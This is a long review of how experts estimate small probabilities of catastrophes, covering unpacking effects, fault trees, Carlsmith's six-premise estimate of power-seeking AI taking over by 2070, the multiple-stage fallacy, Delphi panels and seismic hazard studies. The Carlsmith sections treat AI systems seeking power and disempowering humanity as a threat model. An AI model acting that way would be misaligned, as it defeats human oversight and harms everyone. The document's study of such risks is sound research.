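Suppose an expert has 1 unit of support for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity this decade and 999 units for no such pandemic, which gives an estimate of 0.1%. A researcher then asks separately about natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and the expert finds 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 units of support for them. The total is now 2 units, so the estimate rises to 0.2%. The odds are the ratio of support for the pandemic to support against it, so doubling the support for it doubles the odds.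 This nearly doubles a very small probability but raises a probability of 50% only to 67%.

*Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives two reasons why unpacking might work this way. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, such as a hung jury when they are thinking about alternatives to a guilty verdict. It can also make possibilities they already had in mind more prominent. An expert who is reminded of laboratory accidents should raise the estimate only if the original estimate left them out.

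Practical experience doesn't seem to prevent this bias. Thirty-two men who had planned searches for missing people assessed a fictional case. Those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person had left than did those who first went through the ways the person could still be inside. Most of the men also gave the separate scenarios probabilities that added up to more than the whole. Tversky and Koehler found that this kind of excess is smaller when people judge frequencies, so it might help to ask in how many of 10,000 similar decades a pandemic would occur.

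Listing examples of an event can make it seem less likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples of a category didn't change how likely it seemed, while listing atypical ones made it seem less likely. The original form of support theory can't explain either result. In an earlier experiment by Hadjichristidis and colleagues, students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", though both phrases cover the same deaths. A researcher who illustrates human extinction with its most unusual causes could lower estimates in the same way.

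*Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) reports six studies in which describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. Longer descriptions are harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. Similarly, people who struggle to list ten reasons for something conclude that there are few. These results suggest that listing the ways a pandemic could start might raise a generalist's estimate but leave a virologist's unchanged or lower, though the studies did not compare virologists with generalists.

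### What a list leaves out

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel, the ignition and all other causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches had only small effects. But people judged a source of trouble more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

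When a researcher prunes a branch from a fault tree, people should move its whole probability to "all other causes", but they move only part of it. To explain this, Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people don't think of the missing causes, are unsure what "all other" covers, or trust the tree to be nearly complete. Any of these would matter more for a rare catastrophe than for a car that won't start, because mechanics can check a tree against the thousands of such cars they have seen, but nobody has a record of human extinctions from which to learn which branch is missing.

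How a researcher divides up the possibilities also affects probability estimates. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen showed that people's estimates lean towards an equal split between the categories they see. They suggested that people start by giving every category the same probability, an "ignorance prior", and then don't adjust far enough. In earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich, asking whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week suggested two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2, while asking which day will be hottest suggested seven and a starting point of 1/7. A replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

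Even a slight lean towards an equal split can greatly distort a small probability. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a probability judgment as a weighted sum of the person's support for an event and the equal split. If an expert's own belief is 0.1% and has a weight of 99%, an equal split with a weight of only 1% can still contribute more to the judgment.

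| Categories the expert sees | Equal-split share for catastrophe | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe, nine other outcomes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% | 0.6% |
| Nine kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 90% | 1.0% |

The same expert with the same belief gives estimates that differ by a factor of five. The 1% weight is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for experts on catastrophes. But the bias may well affect any survey that asks experts to divide probability among categories, including those for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's slow and rapid AI scenarios and for the branches of a seismic hazard model.

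### When an extra step makes a story more believable

Adding a required step can make an event seem more likely, even though it can't make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that professional forecasters judged a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union to be less likely than a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens whenever both events do.

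This is unusually direct evidence for rare catastrophes, because the participants were professional forecasters and the event was a rare geopolitical disaster. The invasion gave them a reason relations might collapse. Without it, they had to think of a reason themselves, and many apparently didn't think of an equally good one. So their estimate was probably too low for the break alone, too high for the longer story, or both, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

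The forecasters judged the invasion and the break together as a single story. If they had estimated the probability of the invasion, then the probability of a break following an invasion, and multiplied the two, the longer story would probably have come out less likely. Writing a vivid scenario as a rationale may therefore raise an expert's estimate, while splitting the same scenario into a chain of probabilities may lower it.

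### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-documented chain of steps for an unprecedented catastrophe is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimates the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith first made the report public in April 2021, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out.

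Carlsmith gave a probability and written reasons for each of six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the chance of all six is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

and so on to the sixth. The table shows his figures, the same figures with ten points added to each (capped at 100%), and the later answers of a group of superforecasters.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
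|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
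| The loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six (product) | 5% | 13% | 0.2% |

Two careful people might easily differ by ten percentage points on the probability of any one premise. Adding ten points to all six multiplies the final estimate by about 2.5. Subtracting ten points from each instead gives 1.6%, so the high and low estimates differ almost eightfold.

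Carlsmith acknowledged this instability. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall probability was now above 10%. He didn't give new figures for the premises, but raising each of the original ones by seven percentage points would bring the result to 10%.

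He also rewrote the argument with three premises to check whether the number of premises was affecting his answer. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He considered this a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better test would give the six-premise version to some experts and the three-premise version to others, before either group had seen the other version.

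### What other people did with the same premises

Twelve reviewers gave their own overall estimates, which ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The middle estimates lay between 2% and 3.5%, not far below Carlsmith's figure. All the reviewers had read a long, careful written argument split into the same steps, yet their highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of more than three million.

The chain did make it easier to see where they disagreed. The lowest estimate came from the philosopher David Thorstad, and Carlsmith's was about 230,000 times higher. Two premises account for most of that gap. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% to permanent loss of power, while Carlsmith gave 40% to each. Together, these differences produce a 32,000-fold gap. Thorstad's review asked for a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, the claim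 that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he has since argued at length that the leading defences of this claim don't establish a version strong enough for the argument to work. A reader who saw only the two overall estimates could not have known how much the disagreement depended on this claim.

Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports the answers superforecasters gave when Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked them about the premises. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Their median overall estimate was 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for the premises. They said 6% when asked in different words about a catastrophe from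 out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. That question covers another 130 years and assumes the technology arrives, so the two answers don't necessarily conflict.

The gap between 0.2% and 1% may not be the amount by which the chain lowered their estimates, because a product of medians need not equal the median of people's products. In September 2022, when 21 superforecasters first answered alone, the gap ran the other way, with the medians multiplying to about 0.9% and a median overall estimate of 0.3%. Comparing each person's overall estimate with the product of their own premise probabilities avoids this problem.

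| Person | Product of own premises | Own overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | would have guessed nearer 2% |
| Reviewer Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| A superforecaster | 0.007% | 5% |
| A superforecaster | 0.4% | 15% |
| A superforecaster | 16% | 12% |

These are the exceptions, as more than half of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall estimate that matched the product of their step probabilities, as one would expect if they had just multiplied. People who departed from the product usually went higher. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel said that he was surprised by how small his own answer was and that the long chain of steps might have biased it downwards. Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea. Kokotajlo said that he was more pessimistic than his product for much the same reason.

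Some of the gaps may come from confusion. The superforecaster with a product of 0.007% gave only 6% to the premise that permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, and may have answered a different question from the one Carlsmith meant. Even so, these comparisons are about the closest thing we have to a measurement of how splitting an unprecedented catastrophe into steps changes its estimated probability. They suggest that splitting can lower the estimate several-fold, at least for some people.

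### Do long chains understate the risk?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks such chains are so misleading that nobody should use them. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, compared with 74% in prediction markets.

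Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't update enough when they imagine the earlier steps coming true. The mathematics is easiest to see with two possible worlds. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a candidate is strong, with an 80% chance at each of six stages, or weak, with a 20% chance at each. Before the contest starts, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably a strong one, so the chance of passing the second is 68%. For the third it is 76%, and it goes on rising towards 80%. The correct answer is

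½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ = 13%,

eight times the naive one. The same could be true of AI. If over $1 trillion of damage has already occurred, people have probably been worse at controlling AI than the forecaster expected, and they may be worse at stopping what follows.

He also complains that people overlook alternative routes that skip a step, and that they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If people never assign more than 80% to a single step, their estimate for a six-step catastrophe can't exceed about 26%, however strong the evidence.

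Carlsmith accepts the point about alternative routes and says that his product is a lower bound, because his premises leave out scenarios such as systems that do harm without meeting his definition of APS. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the missing scenarios. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks the problem is much larger. Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in the three-premise version, or 77% overall, and said that even this was probably too low.

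Carlsmith and Soares disagree partly about which outcome requires a long list of conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* says that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring every condition on the list, while Soares thinks any of several failures would be enough. Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly objected that Carlsmith's report asks how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. The choice matters a great deal if people favour moderate probabilities for each step. Giving each of six required steps an 80% probability implies a 26% chance of catastrophe if the steps lead to catastrophe, but a 74% chance if they lead to safety.

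Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work "ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defended the method and pointed out that his probabilities were already conditional. When he considered whether simulating a revived person would be too expensive, for instance, he took into account that any society able to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He knew of no alternative route to success likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that people should therefore trust these predictions less. But he did not think one failed forecast about Trump and one disputed forecast about cryonics were enough to condemn the whole approach.

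That seems fair, because a 2% forecast of something that then happens is weak evidence against a method, and Yudkowsky chose the example after the surprise. Carlsmith adds that some events do need many things to go wrong, and that an argument with few premises can hide this. Someone who estimates the conclusion directly may be making the same mistake as the forecasters who found the invasion story convincing.

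*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes to a catastrophe produces a large total. If ten separate routes each have a true probability of 0.01%, but an expert is uncomfortable writing any number below 0.1%, the total comes out at 1% instead of 0.1%. Splitting a risk by time can have the same effect. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of someone who assigns a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each year of the next century because 99% feels reasonable. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

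Harms was replying to a blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had put the chance of AI taking over or killing everyone at 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. The blogger had said that each stage was conditional on the earlier ones. Harms answered that saying so doesn't guarantee having done it, which is true, but no chain of estimates could ever fully meet that objection. The useful part of his reply is the narrower point that someone who has imagined a particular sequence of events can't then use general uncertainty to set the probability of each step, because doing so puts moderate numbers into the chain.

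### Does splitting make estimates more accurate?

Nobody can yet check the answers to Carlsmith's question, but other kinds of estimate provide some evidence on accuracy. The psychologist Donald MacGregor's review of decomposition supports using it for large and very uncertain quantities, such as how much of some product a country consumes in a year. Kaufman gives the example of a business estimating what share of its website visitors will buy something. He writes, without giving data, that people who estimate the share that gets through each stage do much better than people who guess the final share directly. However, in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, participants who broke their estimates of an insect's toxicity into parts were no more accurate than those who did not.

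Splitting should help when people know more about the steps than about the whole. For example, a business estimating its online sales can count how many visitors reach the payment page. For AI takeover, people know hardly more about the later steps than about the total probability, and nobody has relevant frequency data for several of them.

It is possible to work out how much better known the parts would have to be. Suppose an expert's direct estimate of a small probability is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If the errors in six premises are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale the typical error in the product is √6 times the typical error in one premise. To beat the direct estimate, the expert must therefore usually get each premise right to within a factor of

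10^(1/√6) ≈ 2.6.

That seems achievable for some premises. But if all six errors lean the same way, they don't cancel, and the allowance shrinks to

10^(1/6) ≈ 1.5.

Errors in the probabilities an expert assigns to Carlsmith's premises are probably correlated to some extent. An expert who is too optimistic about how easily people can control AI will tend to be too optimistic about building safe systems, preventing expensive failures and stopping those failures from growing. By estimating the overall probability directly, the same expert could make that mistake only once.

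## Do experts revise when they read one another's anonymous reasons?

Other experts might notice a mistake that runs through all of one person's estimates, but in a meeting they may keep quiet or defer to whoever talks most. The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from each other without meeting, by having them exchange estimates, and sometimes reasons, anonymously and in writing.

Experts in Delphi studies revise their estimates, and their answers usually move closer together. Reading other people's reasons seems to cause fewer revisions than seeing the group's average, but more useful ones. That finding rests mainly on one experiment, and the tasks in this research were very different from estimating the probability of rare catastrophes.

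### How a Delphi study works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the main idea of the Delphi method in 1953 at RAND, a US research organisation. Their 1963 paper, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, describes a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback". The method became popular after Gordon and Helmer used it in 1964 to forecast scientific breakthroughs, with a panel that included the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

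Suppose a government wants to know the chance that a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity this decade. Rowe and Wright describe the classical procedure in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. In the first round, each expert privately lists the issues that matter, and a facilitator turns the lists into a questionnaire. In the second round, the experts give their estimates. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark the ends of the middle half of the answers. Say the median is 0.1% and the middle half runs from 0.03% to 0.5%.

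In the third round, the experts may revise their estimates. A virologist who said 3% may also have to explain anonymously why they think the majority is wrong. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the median or mean of the last round becomes the group's estimate.

Most laboratory experiments leave out much of this. The researchers write the questions themselves, recruit students instead of experts, and repeat the questions only once or twice. They often feed back only a mean or median, without reasons. In *Delphi*, a 1991 review, Rowe, Wright and Bolger concluded that such limited feedback removes any opportunity for the group to gain from its members' knowledge, which cancels out the small benefit of reducing social pressure. Rowe and Wright concede that, on a harsh reading, the various studies have tested different techniques and provide little evidence about Delphi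 itself.

### What a reason adds to a number

Two experts who give the same probability may have the same evidence or quite different evidence, and their estimates don't show which. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of rationales that addresses this problem. In the model, each expert's evidence is a sum of separate pieces, some of them shared with other experts. Unlike an estimate, which reveals only the total, a rationale reveals the pieces, so the next expert can tell which information is new and which the group has already counted.

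With two experts, let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts by which each one's evidence shifts the log-odds, and let X₁₂ be the part they share. Their combined evidence is

X₁ + X₂ − X₁₂.

The experts' estimates reveal X₁ and X₂, but only their reasons reveal X₁₂.

Suppose both experts start from a 0.1% chance of the pandemic. Both have read the same report on laboratory accidents, which triples the odds. Each also knows one fact that the other doesn't, and each fact doubles the odds. Each expert therefore multiplies the odds by six and answers 0.6%. But their combined evidence multiplies the odds by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which gives 1.2%. The last column of the table shows what happens if each private fact halves the odds instead.

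| Estimate | Private facts double the odds | Private facts halve the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert alone | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Average of the two | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Combined as if they shared nothing | 3.5% | 0.22% |
| Combined with the report counted once | 1.2% | 0.075% |

When the experts' private facts are reassuring, both give estimates above 0.1%, but their combined evidence implies a risk below 0.1%. Exchanging reasons can therefore move estimates up or down, even outside the range of the original answers.

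In both cases the two experts agree exactly, so seeing the median would give neither a reason to revise. A classical Delphi would not ask either to explain, because neither is an outlier. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting reasons from the whole panel, since people with similar forecasts may have different reasons for them. They call this advice tentative because nobody had directly compared asking everyone with asking only the outliers.

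The model assumes that the experts all start from the same probability and reason perfectly from their evidence. Real experts may disagree about what the evidence implies, as Carlsmith's reviewers did after reading the same report. The model also assumes that writing a rationale never changes the writer's own estimate, so all the benefit goes to readers.

That leaves experts with little incentive to write a rationale. Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying each expert according to how much their report improves the forecasts of a supervisor, who promises to ignore any estimate that comes without reasons. Under those rules, giving honest estimates and reasons is an equilibrium. The payments depend on a logarithmic score, which normally requires a known outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues also discuss a version for questions whose answers nobody will learn.

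### The early experiments

Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) reported ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to about 350 general-knowledge questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate. How much people changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from the group's median and from the truth.

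The link with the truth matters because moving towards the median can't improve it. If everyone moves part of the way, the answers bunch together but the median stays the same. It changes only if some people cross it, and seeing the median gives them no reason to do that. Some of Dalkey's students presumably thought of something new when they reconsidered the question.

RAND then tested what kind of feedback helps. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise. Telling people their own percentile in the group worked no better than giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made the answers significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them. But the researchers supplied these facts, so the experiment doesn't show that panellists would write down anything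 as useful. Rowe and Wright cite a marketing study by Best (1974) as some evidence that panellists can provide useful reasons, since reasons and averages together led to more accurate judgments than averages alone.

Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, had less success. They asked 324 students to answer four problems, such as estimating the diameter of Jupiter, in three rounds. In the Delphi groups, each student wrote one fact or reason to support each estimate, and the experimenters copied it word for word for the rest of the group. Other groups discussed their estimates face to face between rounds. A third set of students worked alone and thought about the problems again.

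Over the three rounds, the Delphi and discussion groups came to overestimate by more, while the average of the people working alone became more accurate. The differences between the individual averages were not statistically significant. When Boje and Murnighan measured the size of the errors regardless of direction, the Delphi groups and the people working alone were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the discussion groups.

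Most of the students probably had little to offer one another. Some tried to persuade their groups by mentioning an astronomy course or experience handling money in a bank. Rowe and Wright suspect that no form of feedback would have worked with these participants and problems.

Confidence nevertheless rose from round to round. It also rose among Boje and Murnighan's students who worked alone, so repeating a question may be enough to make people surer of their answers. A researcher who takes rising confidence as a sign that a panel has learned something could easily be wrong. In Hoffmann and colleagues' toxicity experiment, by contrast, people became less sure of an estimate when they had to justify it.

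### Fewer changes, but better ones

To separate the effect of reasons from the effect of numbers, Rowe and Wright compared three conditions in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Participants forecast economic and political events, then reconsidered their forecasts after seeing the group's means and medians, other people's reasons without any averages, or, in the control condition, no feedback.

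Accuracy improved in all three conditions, and most when people read reasons. These participants were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but the changes they did make tended to improve accuracy. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright add that the larger changes in the other two conditions did not tend to be towards more accurate answers. That is hard to reconcile with the improvement they had reported in every condition, unless the two statements are based on different measures.

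In their explanation, Rowe and Wright distinguish normative influence, which is pressure to agree with others, from informational influence, which is learning from them. They concluded that informational influence is weaker but more useful. If so, the number of experts who revise is a poor measure of how well a Delphi study has worked, because a panel that revises little after reading reasons may have gained more than one that quickly converges on the median.

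People can improve their estimates just by answering again, as those in the control condition did. Rowe and Wright cite two laboratory studies, one of them by Boje and Murnighan, in which feedback was no better than asking again and may have been worse. Without a control group that answers again without feedback, a researcher running any Delphi study can't tell whether an estimate improved because of the reasons, the averages or a second look at the question.

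This also limits what we can infer about rationales from Delphi's good overall record. Rowe and Wright compare Delphi with "statistical groups", in which researchers average the estimates of people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. If the ties are excluded, chance alone would produce at least 12 wins out of 14 only about 0.6% of the time. Against ordinary meetings, Delphi won five comparisons, lost one and tied one. But most of the feedback in this research consisted of means or medians alone. In their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright argued that a Delphi closer to the original design might do better than the laboratory versions. That seems plausible, but few researchers had tested such a procedure.

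### The pull of the majority

Anonymity saves experts from contradicting a famous colleague in person, but a summary of the group's answers still shows them where the majority stands. Bolger and Wright reviewed social psychology research in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that some pressure to agree remains in Delphi. They also warned that a panellist's confidence may reflect status rather than expertise. Harold Sackman went further and dismissed Delphi's consensus as the product of manipulated group suggestion, in a critique that RAND itself published.

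Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested how people respond to reasons when the majority disagrees with them. They asked 252 people online to answer ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. After giving an answer, a reason and a confidence level, each participant read 6 to 18 other answers with reasons. The researchers had collected these earlier from 30 other people and chose them so that two-thirds always disagreed with the participant.

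Even so, participants changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten. Changes for the worse were about as common as changes for the better, and neither the size of the group nor the variety of reasons affected accuracy. On one question, a large majority of changes were for the worse, so participants evidently found some wrong arguments persuasive. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed more answers, but those who were less confident did not. In a 2011 study of Australian rules football forecasts, Bolger and others had found that less confident people were more likely to change their answers.

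Good and bad changes were evenly balanced, but most participants started with the right answer on eight of the ten questions, so they abandoned a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. For example, if 35 of every 100 answers were wrong and people changed five in each direction, they would have abandoned 14% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. Everyone faced the same two-to-one opposition, so the size of the majority can't explain this difference. The reasons may have helped slightly, or people who were wrong may have had weaker grounds for their answers from the start.

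People changed fewer answers in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, but changed more again as the groups grew to 19. Bolger and colleagues speculate that people weigh the arguments when there are only a few and follow the majority when there are too many to weigh. They did not test this, but if it is right, sending a large panel's rationales to every member could increase the pressure to follow the majority, which the rationales are supposed to counteract.

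Moving estimates of small probabilities towards the median would have a side effect that is easy to mistake for learning. The table shows five experts who each move halfway to the median in log-odds.

| Expert | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| B | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.22% |
| E | 5% | 0.72% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mean | 1.13% | 0.23% |

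The mean falls by a factor of five although nobody has learned anything about the risk. Expert E accounts for most of the original mean, so E's revision changes it more than everyone else's. A researcher who reported only means might conclude that discussion had reassured the panel, and one who reported only medians might conclude that it had no effect.

More rounds won't necessarily improve estimates. According to Rowe and Wright, one study found that the quality of estimates rose until the fourth round and then stopped rising, while another found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Rowe and Wright think three structured rounds are generally enough. They also say it would be a mistake to hold extra rounds to force a consensus if experts have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

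### Who stays until the last round

Delphi panels tend to shrink after each round, and rationales give the members more to read. Losing people matters most when those who leave hold unusual views. Belton, Wright and colleagues cite evidence in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that dissenters are more likely to drop out when many people leave. If eight experts on a panel say 0.1% and two say 5%, the mean is 1.08%. If the two with the higher estimate leave, the mean falls to 0.1%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only the experts who answered both rounds avoids mistaking dropout for revision, but it doesn't recover the missing views.

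It isn't clear that rationales make people drop out. Belton and colleagues analysed the workload in what appears to be the same experiment as Bolger and colleagues'. On a standard questionnaire that rates how demanding a task is from 0 to 100, the median was 53, close to typical scores for video games and computer work. It did not rise significantly with the size of the group. In groups of 19, people who read varied reasons rated the work about 7 points more demanding than people who read the same few reasons in different words. But the participants read short comments on ten yes-or-no questions, which is a lighter task than reading several pages of argument about each route to human extinction.

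Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, studied drop-out among real experts, who rated items on a questionnaire over several rounds. After the first round, some received only rationales, and others received rationales and summary statistics. More dropped out of the group that received both. Since everyone received rationales, the experiment can't show how many would have stayed without them.

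The two groups changed their ratings by about the same amount, but on one section of the questionnaire, agreement fell among the experts who saw only rationales. This fits the idea that much of the convergence in Delphi comes from showing people the group's numbers. Experts who read only rationales may discover disagreements they would have missed from the numbers alone, like that between the two pandemic experts who both said 0.6% for different reasons. A drop in agreement can look like failure to an organisation that wants a consensus, but it could be the most useful result of the exercise for one that wants to know how uncertain the risk is. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show which experts were closer to the truth.

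### Why the results are mixed

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that reasons help when a panelist knows something relevant that the others don't, and writes it down. RAND deliberately added relevant facts, whereas the students who guessed Jupiter's diameter mostly had none to share. Rowe and Wright describe a similar pattern in a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, who ran panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In a 1983 study by Riggs, Delphi also improved students' forecasts of a college football game more when they knew more about the game.

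By that standard, rare catastrophes should suit Delphi well. A virologist, a historian of epidemics and a specialist in laboratory safety have different evidence about pandemics, and each can recognise some of the others' mistakes. But they also need to tell a good reason from a merely persuasive one. Bolger and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisers who gave reasons were much more likely to have their advice accepted, and written reasons worked better than spoken ones. If the most persuasive member of a panel is wrong about an extinction risk, the others will have no outcome to check that member's claims against.

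None of these experiments shows what experts do with very small probabilities. Participants in the early ones mostly estimated general-knowledge quantities, and Meijering and Tobi's experts gave ratings. Boje and Murnighan did have people estimate likelihoods in two problems, but the correct answers were about 81 and 64 in 100. They adapted those problems from a 1973 study by Gustafson and colleagues, in which people's estimates were no better, and sometimes worse, after they saw the group's answers.

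Bolger and colleagues' main analysis used yes-or-no answers, which can't show the changes that matter most for a rare catastrophe. An expert who read a convincing argument and raised an estimate from 0.1% to 10% would have answered "no" both times and been counted as not changing their mind.

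## What have engineers and earth scientists gained from recording experts' reasons?

Engineers and earth scientists have to estimate the very small probabilities that most Delphi experiments left out. Recording experts' judgments and reasons has helped them see why two estimates of the same danger differ and sometimes correct a mistake. There is much less evidence that doing so makes the estimates more accurate.

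### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

In 1886 a large earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina. Almost a century later, the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear plants, to assess how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the annual probability of strong shaking at 69 plants. It also encouraged the power companies to run their own study, which they did through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

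Livermore questioned 11 experts individually about where and how often earthquakes occur, and five more about how shaking weakens with distance. EPRI grouped its earth scientists into six teams and had its analysts choose three models of ground motion. According to a 1997 review by the National Research Council, the two studies ranked the plants in about the same order, but Livermore's mean probabilities were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians were much closer than the means.

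Part of the gap came from one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whom the reports identify only as AE5. In a 1992 standard, the US Department of Energy (DOE) noted that the results were extremely sensitive to his input, particularly for plants on rock. For example, if four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert accounts for 96% of the mean. Because Livermore had recorded each expert's input separately, analysts could redo the calculation without AE5, and DOE based its correction on that version.

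Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reports that the mean probabilities of shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity fell by a factor of 5 to 30. The experts' new answers about how often earthquakes occur lowered the mean by a factor of about five. Their preferred rates hardly changed, but their ranges of uncertainty had become much narrower.

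A better question seems to explain much of this. In the 1980s, Livermore had asked the experts for a and b in the standard formula

log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m, and for their uncertainty about each. Suppose an area has one earthquake a year of magnitude 4 or more, and an expert thinks b could be 0.9 or 1.1. To fit the record, a must be 3.6 in the first case and 4.4 in the second. These pairs imply an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more about every 500 or every 2,000 years. But a computer that draws a and b separately will sometimes combine 4.4 with 0.9, which implies one every 80 years, or 3.6 with 1.1, which implies one every 12,600 years. The range grows from a factor of 4 to a factor of about 160, and the expert believes in neither extreme. In 1992, Livermore instead asked how many earthquakes to expect at two specific magnitudes.

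Narrowing a range can lower its mean without changing its median. DOE notes that Livermore's probabilities roughly followed a lognormal distribution, for which

mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If the median is 1 in 100,000 and there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies within a factor of 10 of it, the mean is 14 in 100,000. If there is the same chance that it lies within a factor of 3, the mean is 1.8 in 100,000.

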